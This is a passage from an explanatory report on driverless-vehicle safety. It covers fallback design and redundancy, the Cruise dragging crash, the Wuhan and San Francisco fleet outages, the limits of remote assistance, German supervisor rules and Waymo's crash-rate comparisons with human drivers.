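All three legal systems need a reliable record of when automated driving was on, when the car asked the user to take over and what the user did. German law already requires the car to store the time and place of each change of control and each takeover request. The Chinese draft would let police obtain the car's data after an accident, according to *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* (吴, 2026). But the manufacturer usually controls those data and may have the most to lose from them. Zheng told Sixth Tone that carmakers could tamper with a system after an accident to avoid liability, and that China still needs clearer rules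 on how long to keep the records and how to protect them.

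## How does a driverless vehicle bring itself to safety?

A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to answer a takeover request, so its automated driving system must perform every fallback itself. That takes five steps:

1. detect the fault;
2. establish what still works;
3. choose a manoeuvre;
4. carry it out with the remaining equipment;
5. protect the people in and around the vehicle once it has stopped.

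Each step depends on the ones before it. A second set of brakes is useless if the system never detects that the first has failed. Even a smooth pull-over does harm if someone is lying under the car, as happened in San Francisco in October 2023.

### Finding the fault and judging what is left

A driverless vehicle detects many faults by having its parts check one another. One computer can send another a regular signal, and the second treats a missing signal as a failure. The vehicle can also compare sensors that measure the same thing, since their readings should agree. Waymo's robotaxis have two inertial measurement systems, which track the car's motion, check each other's readings and can each take over from the other. When two units disagree, the vehicle can't tell from that alone which one is wrong, so engineers also need a tie-breaker, such as a third unit, a self-test or the speed of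 the wheels.

After finding a fault, the system has to work out how well the car can still drive. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used five degraded states for this, according to a report it filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Works until the end of the shift |
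| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses the secondary system to slow gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

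A driverless car stops sooner when the fault is more serious. This limits how long it drives with damaged equipment, but after the most serious faults it also leaves the car in the least safe places to stop.

SAE International's J3016 allows for this kind of decline. A Level 4 system performing the fallback may limit its speed and manoeuvres, which SAE calls "limp-home mode", and may temporarily drive outside its operational design domain. For example, a car built for dry weather that is caught in a cloudburst must drive in the rain until it reaches somewhere to stop.

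### What the car needs two of

In an ordinary car, the driver's muscles are a backup. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with some effort, and if the brake booster fails, a hard push on the pedal still slows the car. With nobody at the controls, a failed steering motor could leave the car unable to steer. Waymo therefore duplicates the parts that steer and stop the car, as well as the computer that controls them.

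| Function | Waymo's published backup |
|---|---|
| Computing | A second on-board computer that is always running |
| Avoiding collisions | Independent systems that watch the road ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the car |
| Steering | A second motor system, with its own controllers and power supply |
| Braking | A full second braking system |
| Power | An independent source for each critical driving system |
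| Tracking the car's motion | Two inertial measurement systems |

One type of sensor can only partly replace another. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar can detect a lorry when a camera has failed, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. A car that lost all its forward cameras might therefore be able to pull over but not to cross a junction safely.

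Waymo publishes no failure rates with this list, so the list is good evidence of what the company has duplicated but not of how reliably the backups work.

### Shutting down or driving on

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if it responds to a fault by shutting down in a harmless state, and fail-operational if it keeps working. A lift can stop and grip its rails, but a car on a motorway needs steering and brakes until it is stationary. From 100 kilometres per hour, braking at 3 metres per second squared takes just over 9 seconds and 129 metres, and reaching a shoulder may take longer. So even a driverless car that always stops after a fault must be fail-operational until it has stopped.

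Designs differ in how long the car can keep driving after a fault. On its website, Waymo describes a second computer that brings the car to a safe stop if the first fails. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a more capable design in which two computers normally work as one unit and either can take over if the other has a fault. The company gives no limit on how long the car may then keep driving.

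Driving on after one computer fails can get the car off a motorway or back to a depot, but leaves it without a backup computer. Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average. The chance that the working computer also fails is 1 in 600,000 during a one-minute pull-over and 1 in 20,000 over the remaining half-hour of a trip. A sensible compromise is to continue only as far as the first good stopping place.

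### When the duplicates fail together

If two such computers fail independently, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 1 in 100 million. But if 1 failure in 100 has a cause that disables both, the chance rises to about 1 in a million. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it often limits how much duplication can improve safety.

A single cause can disable both a system and its backup. Mud can cover every camera on one side of a car, and the same software error can crash two identical computers at once. Waymo connects its computers to the vehicle's liquid cooling system, so its engineers would also have to guard against coolant leaks. Separate power supplies help, as do backups that work differently from the main system, such as radar for fog or a separate collision-avoidance system that can brake when the main system does not respond.

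A single event can also stop a whole fleet. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff for confirmation. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that these requests overwhelmed the company, which then told the fleet to pull over and park. Waymo announced a software update to help the cars cross such junctions "more decisively". That should prevent some unnecessary stops, but a car that asks for help less often has to judge more junctions correctly by itself.

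Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the outage, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In the same article, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says regulators should now demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police blamed a suspected system failure, which Caixin Global (2026) says triggered safety stops. The stops almost certainly had a common cause, because a hundred unrelated faults would not occur at once.

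Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped robotaxis. China then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles and required local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Stopping may be the right response for one faulty car, but a hundred cars stopping at once block roads and need the same recovery crews.

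### Where should the car stop?

A car that can still steer may have several places to stop. One way to choose between them is to estimate the expected harm of each:

expected harm = manoeuvre risk + risk per minute while stopped × minutes until help arrives

SAE International likewise suggests that a system could weigh the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place, but it gives no numbers. The numbers below are invented and represent the expected number of serious crashes when a car on a motorway waits 15 minutes for help.

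| Choice | Manoeuvre | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 0.0001 | 15 × 0.002 = 0.0300 | 0.0301 |
| Stop on the shoulder | 0.001 | 15 × 0.0001 = 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| Stop on the shoulder after losing the side sensors | 0.05 | 15 × 0.0001 = 0.0015 | 0.0515 |

Pulling onto the shoulder is ten times as risky as braking in the lane, but it gets the car out of the way of fast traffic, so the total harm is only about a twelfth as large. If the side sensors have failed, the car cannot tell whether another vehicle is alongside. Changing lanes then becomes so dangerous that stopping in the lane is the better choice. (In Walker Smith's terms, the lane is now the attainable condition, but the shoulder is still the expected one.)

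The better choice also depends on how soon help arrives. If the car has lost its side sensors, stopping in the lane and moving to the shoulder have equal expected harm when the wait is about 26 minutes. For longer waits, moving to the shoulder is better, even though the move itself is dangerous. If many cars stop together and the wait grows to two hours, the expected harm is 0.2401 for stopping in the lane and 0.0620 for moving to the shoulder.

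Driving on is sometimes safer than stopping immediately. Suppose the car has lost one of its two computers but can still drive normally, and a car park is four minutes away. If the risk is 0.0003 per minute while driving and 0.00001 per minute while waiting in the car park, four minutes of driving and 15 minutes of waiting carry a total risk of 0.00135, about half that of stopping on the shoulder. A fail-operational design is valuable because it lets the car keep driving after such a failure.

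### Who sets the numbers?

The manufacturer sets the thresholds for stopping, because neither J3016 nor the UN's 2026 rules do, though it may never write them down as probabilities. Cruise's five states include no probabilities, but they still imply a judgement about when driving on becomes more dangerous than stopping in a lane.

Some choices are clear even when the estimates are poor. With all its sensors working, the example car should choose the shoulder unless the true risk of waiting in the lane is less than a twelfth of the estimate. The choice is much less certain with the side sensors lost, because the shoulder would be better again if the risk of waiting in the lane were 0.0035 per minute instead of 0.002.

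Companies would struggle to measure that risk precisely enough. If they recorded ten serious crashes in 5,000 minutes of lane stops, the best estimate would be 0.002 crashes per minute, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.001 to 0.0037, too wide to settle the choice. Nobody should wait for ten serious crashes to get even that estimate. Simulation can help, but its results depend on assumptions about how the drivers behind will react. The risk also changes with speed, traffic and darkness, so a single figure would not suit every road.

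Adding up the harm also doesn't show who bears it. Stopping in the lane endangers the passengers and the people in the vehicles behind, whereas pulling across a cycle lane endangers cyclists. The company has its own interest in keeping streets clear, because blocking them brings bad publicity. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask for the assumptions behind a stopping routine and to compare them with records of what happens to stopped cars.

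### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over.

Cruise's filing contains a report that the company commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below come from Exponent's analysis, except the time for the remote staff's connection, which comes from Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

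| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's system commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h, but the system records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over, and reaches 12 km/h |
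| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

Exponent traced the second movement to the error about where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the system placed her beside the car. Cruise's software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, and responded by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system rejected the position as a stopping place and drove on.

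Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman points to functional insufficiencies, where every part may work as built but the design cannot handle the situation. A spare computer running the same software on the same sensor data would probably have made the same error. The system never recognised that a person was under the car, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others. Otherwise, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet (30 metres), according to the law firm's report.

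The reports disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have avoided it even by reacting to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been enough, since the Nissan hit the pedestrian more than two seconds before that point. Koopman argues that the robotaxi should have treated a collision in the next lane as a warning. A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent gives a typical reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, and braking takes about another second.

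As for the dragging, Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman recommends that after a collision the vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until the system knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move away quickly.

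The stopping formula supports the wait. At the invented lane risk of 0.002 per minute, waiting one minute is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 500 chance that moving would seriously injure someone and that checking first would prevent the injury. The chance here was surely higher, because the robotaxi had just hit something and Cruise's software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist.

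Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 driverless systems. The company said that with its updated software the robotaxi would have stayed still. By then, California had suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, partly because regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had known about it before Cruise briefed officials the day after the crash. Staff had relied on a video to reveal the dragging, but connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly in three of the meetings. The firm did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead them.

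### After the car has stopped

In SAE International's example of a Level 4 fallback, the system disables the vehicle's propulsion, which protects anyone under or near the car. In San Francisco, emergency crews had to ask Cruise's remote staff to keep a robotaxi still while the crews worked.

Driverless cars still sometimes move when they should not. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had failed to stay stopped in response to police hand signals and some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recalls came days after California barred Waymo from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). These problems could also affect a fallback. A closed lane may look like a good place to stop because it has no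 traffic, but road workers may be using it.

Passengers need protection too. In Wuhan, a man surnamed Lu spent nearly two hours in a robotaxi stopped in the middle of a ring road, with lorries speeding past on both sides. He told City News Service that the car's SOS system was useless (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). Caixin Global reported that other passengers got out among moving traffic.

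Whether passengers are safer inside or outside a stopped car depends on the danger. Someone inside can be hit from behind but has some protection, while someone on foot has none. If the car is on fire, everyone must get out. Passengers therefore need doors that open even if the computers and main power have failed, exits that disabled people can use, and a quick answer from somebody who can see the traffic.

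### Should passengers have any controls?

Under J3016, a Level 3 system should hand over control when the user asks, because the user may have noticed a fault that the system does not monitor. At Level 4, SAE International allows designs that prevent anyone from taking over, "in order to reduce crash risk". A Level 4 system that allows takeover may delay it. For example, a car in a fast convoy with gaps too small for human drivers may leave the convoy before handing over control.

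It makes sense for a robotaxi to refuse to let passengers drive. A passenger may be drunk, half asleep or too young to drive, and a frightened person who grabs the wheel could turn a controlled stop into a crash. But passengers can notice dangers that the system has missed, such as smoke in the cabin or a person trapped under the car, so they need a way to stop the car, which takes less skill than driving it.

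SAE International mentions an emergency stop lever for vehicles that a person cannot drive. When a passenger pulls it, the car stops on a shoulder if one is available and in its path if not. AVSC, an industry group, recommends giving passengers a way to intervene in what they perceive as an emergency. Its guidance on emergency trip interruption covers communication with fleet staff and precautions against misuse.

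A stop button would work better with two functions than with a single fixed response. One function would tell the car to stop at the next safe place. The other would work only at low speed or when the car was stationary, and would hold it still until staff had checked around it. A button that always made the car brake in its lane could make a prank on a motorway deadly, while one that always made it pull over could cause the kind of harm seen in the Cruise crash, where the car needed to stay where it was. Both functions should be able to operate the backup brakes without going through the main computer, so that they still work if that computer fails.

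Some robotaxis no longer have a steering wheel (Becher, 2026). Removing it stops passengers from interfering but makes a stranded car harder to move. According to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), customer service told one passenger to stay in his robotaxi, and after an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out safely. A vehicle without a steering wheel would need another way for trained people to move it, such as a plug-in controller. If a vehicle keeps its wheel and pedals, the manufacturer could lock them and let only recovery staff and the police unlock them.

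## Can a remote operator replace the person in the driver's seat?

When a driverless vehicle stops because it cannot decide what to do, a remote operator hundreds of kilometres away can look through its cameras and help it continue. But in an emergency, the operator usually cannot respond fast enough to replace a driver in the vehicle.

### Advice and control

SAE International's J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, which people often confuse. Remote assistance is information or advice given to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage. In one of J3016's examples, a Level 4 vehicle reaches unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot get past. A remote person gives it a new path, and the vehicle drives that path by itself. In another, the vehicle stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. The remote person sees that it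 is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle in real time from a distance. The remote driver watches the road and can overrule the automated driving system. In SAE's example, a delivery vehicle on a closed campus breaks down and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver then drives it back to its yard.

The difference between remote assistance and remote driving matters most when something fails. In remote assistance, the automated driving system still performs the whole driving task and any fallback, even while a person is advising it. If a vehicle waiting for advice developed a brake fault, it would have to handle the fault itself. J3016 also allows for a remote fallback-ready user, who becomes a remote driver on taking over. That would be a Level 3 design with the user outside the vehicle, and a slow connection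 would lengthen every takeover.

### How far the car travels before help arrives

Camera images take time to reach the remote operator, and commands take time to come back. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from US Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. During that delay, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 16 kilometres per hour, 4 metres at 50 and 11 metres at 130, so no single limit on delay can suit every speed.

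Markey questioned seven American operators. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries. Some also gave his staff further figures for one-way delay.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back | – |
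| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

A remote driver would experience the delay in both directions. By Motional's figures, it would total 380 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 5.3 metres. Motional's staff only give advice, so the delay matters much less for them.

The operator's reaction time adds more delay than the network connection. A remote operator who has just received a request did not see the last minute of the trip and cannot feel the car move, so they first have to work out what is happening. Optimistically, they might do this and brake within three seconds, about the average for a driver in the car, with the connection adding another 0.3 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car would travel 46 metres before it started to brake and another 16 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared, for a total of 62 metres. An automated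 system that reacts in half a second would stop the car in 23 metres.

A faster network would hardly help. With no delay at all, the remote person would still need 58 metres instead of 62.

Waymo told Markey that its staff take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a request, and that requests are not designed to help avoid collisions. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the robotaxi had started to pull over in under two.

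### When the connection fails

The event that makes a car need help may also break its connection to the remote operator. An electrical fault can disable the car's radio, a breakdown in a tunnel can leave it without a signal, and a power cut can shut down mobile networks along with the traffic lights.

A remote link's average reliability can overstate how often it works when a vehicle needs help. If a link works 99.9% of the time and vehicles request help at random moments, 1 request in 1,000 will fail to get through. But if 1 request in 50 comes from a tunnel or a district without power, where the link works only half the time, about 11 in 1,000 will fail.

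A vehicle must therefore be able to stop safely without the remote link, and the companies say theirs can. According to Aurora, a lorry that gets no answer should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the freeway. Motional's cars stop in a safe position if the connection drops while staff are helping them. Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. These statements describe what the designs should do and include no test results.

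The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats such stops as evidence that the cars rely on timely help. They do need help to complete some trips, but a car that can stop safely without a link does not need help for the fallback. If cars stop whenever the link drops, however, the failure of a city's mobile network could halt a whole fleet within minutes.

### A thousand requests at once

One remote operator can serve many cars only if the cars rarely need help at the same time. If 1,000 cars needed help at once and each request took 30 seconds, 20 operators would have 50 requests each, and the last car would wait 25 minutes. With 40 operators, it would still wait 12.5 minutes.

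A smaller surge can also create a long queue. Twenty people can answer 40 requests a minute. If 50 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will be answered only after 15 minutes. Cars waiting at junctions may block other cars, which then send requests of their own.

A company can keep extra remote operators for surges in requests, but they would have little to do on most days. It can program the cars to request help less often, but the cars would then handle some situations without the human review their designers intended. It can also answer the most urgent requests first, if it can identify them, such as when a stopped car is blocking an ambulance.

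### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars overwhelmed its remote staff with requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually paused the service and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

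*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals that day, so there was roughly one long stop for every four or five crossings, although some of the stops may have happened away from signals. The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stoppages, and one car can stop several times.

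The city held a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, which can be fatal for a patient, and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In January, Waymo had told state regulators that its stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

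The surge also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Rules that California approved four months after the outage allow 30 seconds to answer such calls.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The cars did seem to follow their design, but they were designed to send confirmation requests at dark signals, which let one power cut produce so many requests. Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

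Waymo told the hearing that it had updated its cars' software, given its hotline staff more training, and set up a triage system for operational problems. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but did not say how many people it had added. Without that number, outsiders cannot estimate how long the queue would be in an earthquake.

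In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. More remote staff might have rerouted some of the cars sooner, but they could not have helped a car through deep water.

### What the companies disclose

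All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help. Waymo said requests per mile had fallen and its cars resolve the vast majority of them before anyone answers. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests its cars have become better at getting around obstacles, but because Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, the percentages do not show how often its cars need help overall.

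Waymo also keeps its ratio of staff to vehicles confidential, but it has published enough to estimate it. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, when the fleet had just over 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, or fewer if some were parked at depots. If all 3,000 had asked for 30 seconds of help at once, the last would have waited more than 21 minutes, even if every agent could answer every kind of request. In practice, agents may handle only the kinds they are certified for.

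The companies were more open about where their staff work and what they may do.

| Company | Location of staff | Most direct form of help |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Information or advice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggesting or approving a manoeuvre |
| Motional | Nevada | Approving the car's plan or suggesting another path |
| Nuro | United States | Limited, structured input |
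| Zoox | United States | Suggesting a path |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Prompting a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Driving the car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |

Tesla's staff can do what J3016 calls remote driving. The company describes it as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position, and the staff must start from a standstill. The 10 mph limit is sensible, since a car at that speed travels little more than a metre during a 300-millisecond delay. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but its 2 mph tool comes close. A specially trained agent could use it to move a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training. Both tools could shorten the time a stranded car spends in traffic, but they work only after the car has stopped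 itself or nearly done so.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, which Markey's office considers an unnecessary risk. Their knowledge of American traffic law matters more than the extra tenth of a second in the connection, which adds little when an answer takes several seconds. Waymo says it trains these agents in local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to staff in the United States.

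Companies have far more control over remote staff than over the owner of a Level 3 car. Waymo gives 45% of its agents a random drug and alcohol test every three months. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and it removes anyone too tired to continue. Remote staff can still get tired, as Aurora's shifts last 12 hours and some are at night. But unlike a driver alone in a car, a tired agent can hand over to a colleague.

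### Wrong answers and questions nobody asks

Every company told Markey that its automated driving system would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. A car can use its sensors to reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, but it is much harder for it to reject a wrong answer to a query it sent because it was uncertain.

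The car may also fail to request help. Waymo's agents respond to requests and do not watch the cars continuously, so a car that misjudges a situation without detecting a problem gets no help. This is the remote version of a silent failure. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a robotaxi that tried to pass a police car on a California freeway while the officer was weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back. A person watching the video would probably have told the robotaxi to stay behind. But if its software did not recognise the situation as unusual, nothing would have prompted it to request help.

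Constant supervision would catch more of these mistakes, but it would give remote staff the same monotonous job that makes people in cars sleepy and inattentive. If each car needed its own supervisor, the company would also save little labour compared with employing drivers.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's road traffic act has defined a remote role, called the technical supervisor, since 2021. The supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate a Level 4 vehicle and authorise it to carry out a manoeuvre.

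Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the only way past is over a solid line. According to a Library of Congress summary of the German law (2021), a vehicle that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must bring itself to a minimal risk state. A Deutscher Bundestag document says the supervisor must then assess an alternative manoeuvre and release the vehicle to perform it. The vehicle does the driving throughout. It must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger others, and return to the minimal risk state if it loses its connection. Both requirements were already in the draft that Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving* summarises.

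The supervisor "is not a substitute for the driver" and need not monitor the vehicle constantly, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). The vehicle's owner is responsible for the supervisor's tasks but may entrust them to someone else. The government issued a separate ordinance for remote driving in July 2025, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. German law thus treats remote advice separately from remote control, much as J3016 does.

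The digital industry association Bitkom wants companies, as well as individuals, to be eligible as technical supervisors. Its *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) presents this as part of making supervision practical for larger fleets. A company can cover shifts and absences more easily than a named person can, but the law would need to ensure investigators could still identify who authorised a bad manoeuvre.

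The United States has no federal standard for delay in remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey has asked the road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office has announced a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Companies can follow a voluntary guide from AVSC, an industry group. In 2025, Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against that guide. The audit examined training and daily operations, which is useful but does not show whether staff could handle a citywide surge in requests for help.

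### Slow problems and fast ones

Remote staff are most useful when the car has stopped or is moving slowly and the difficulty is interpreting what is there, such as an empty bag or a confusing pick-up area. In these situations, a wrong guess by the car could do harm, but taking a few seconds to think usually does little harm. Staff can also talk to a frightened passenger, arrange a tow or explain to the police what the car is about to do.

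A remote operator cannot be the backstop for a child running into the road or a steering failure at speed. The car has to handle those emergencies with its own sensors, brakes and backup systems, because the danger may be over before the operator has opened the video feed.

Once a car has stopped after a collision, a remote person may be able to check whether somebody is lying underneath before it moves again, as Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash. Waymo alerts its staff to a suspected collision in about a tenth of a second, but its cars are designed to pull over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. This design doesn't rely on the remote connection, but it is safe only if the car can tell by itself that nobody is in the way or trapped beneath it.

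## How safe are vehicles without a human fallback, and how safe must they be?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The largest comparison, which Waymo publishes on its safety data hub, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

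| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo (or the benchmark car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. For all injuries, Waymo had about 183 crashes compared with 1,024 for human drivers, and the same interval is about 79% to 85%.

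The reduction varies with the type of crash. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169. The latest peer-reviewed version of the comparison, which Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the reduction in that version was also largest for intersection crashes.

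Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a company report of an October 2026 crash in Atlanta. A speeding car hit an SUV at an intersection, continued into the Waymo's lane and hit the Waymo, which had already stopped. Two people in the speeding car reported serious injuries.

### Building the human benchmark

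People do not report every scrape, while driverless companies have had to report even very minor contact. Waymo therefore builds its benchmark for injury crashes in several steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and miles driven from the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are.
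3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
4. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

Without the last step, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower than that. An independent study of Waymo suggests that the weighting by location may matter more.

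### Do independent studies agree?

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They started with the crash reports that companies operating automated vehicles must send to NHTSA. After removing duplicates, crashes during manual driving and trivial events, they had 736 crashes from mid-2021 to 2024. They judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for only 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no driver.

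Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). They ran into the vehicle ahead at 9% of the human rate. Other drivers hit them from behind at 60% of the human rate, but the confidence interval extends to 103%, so there may be no real difference. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was slightly above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

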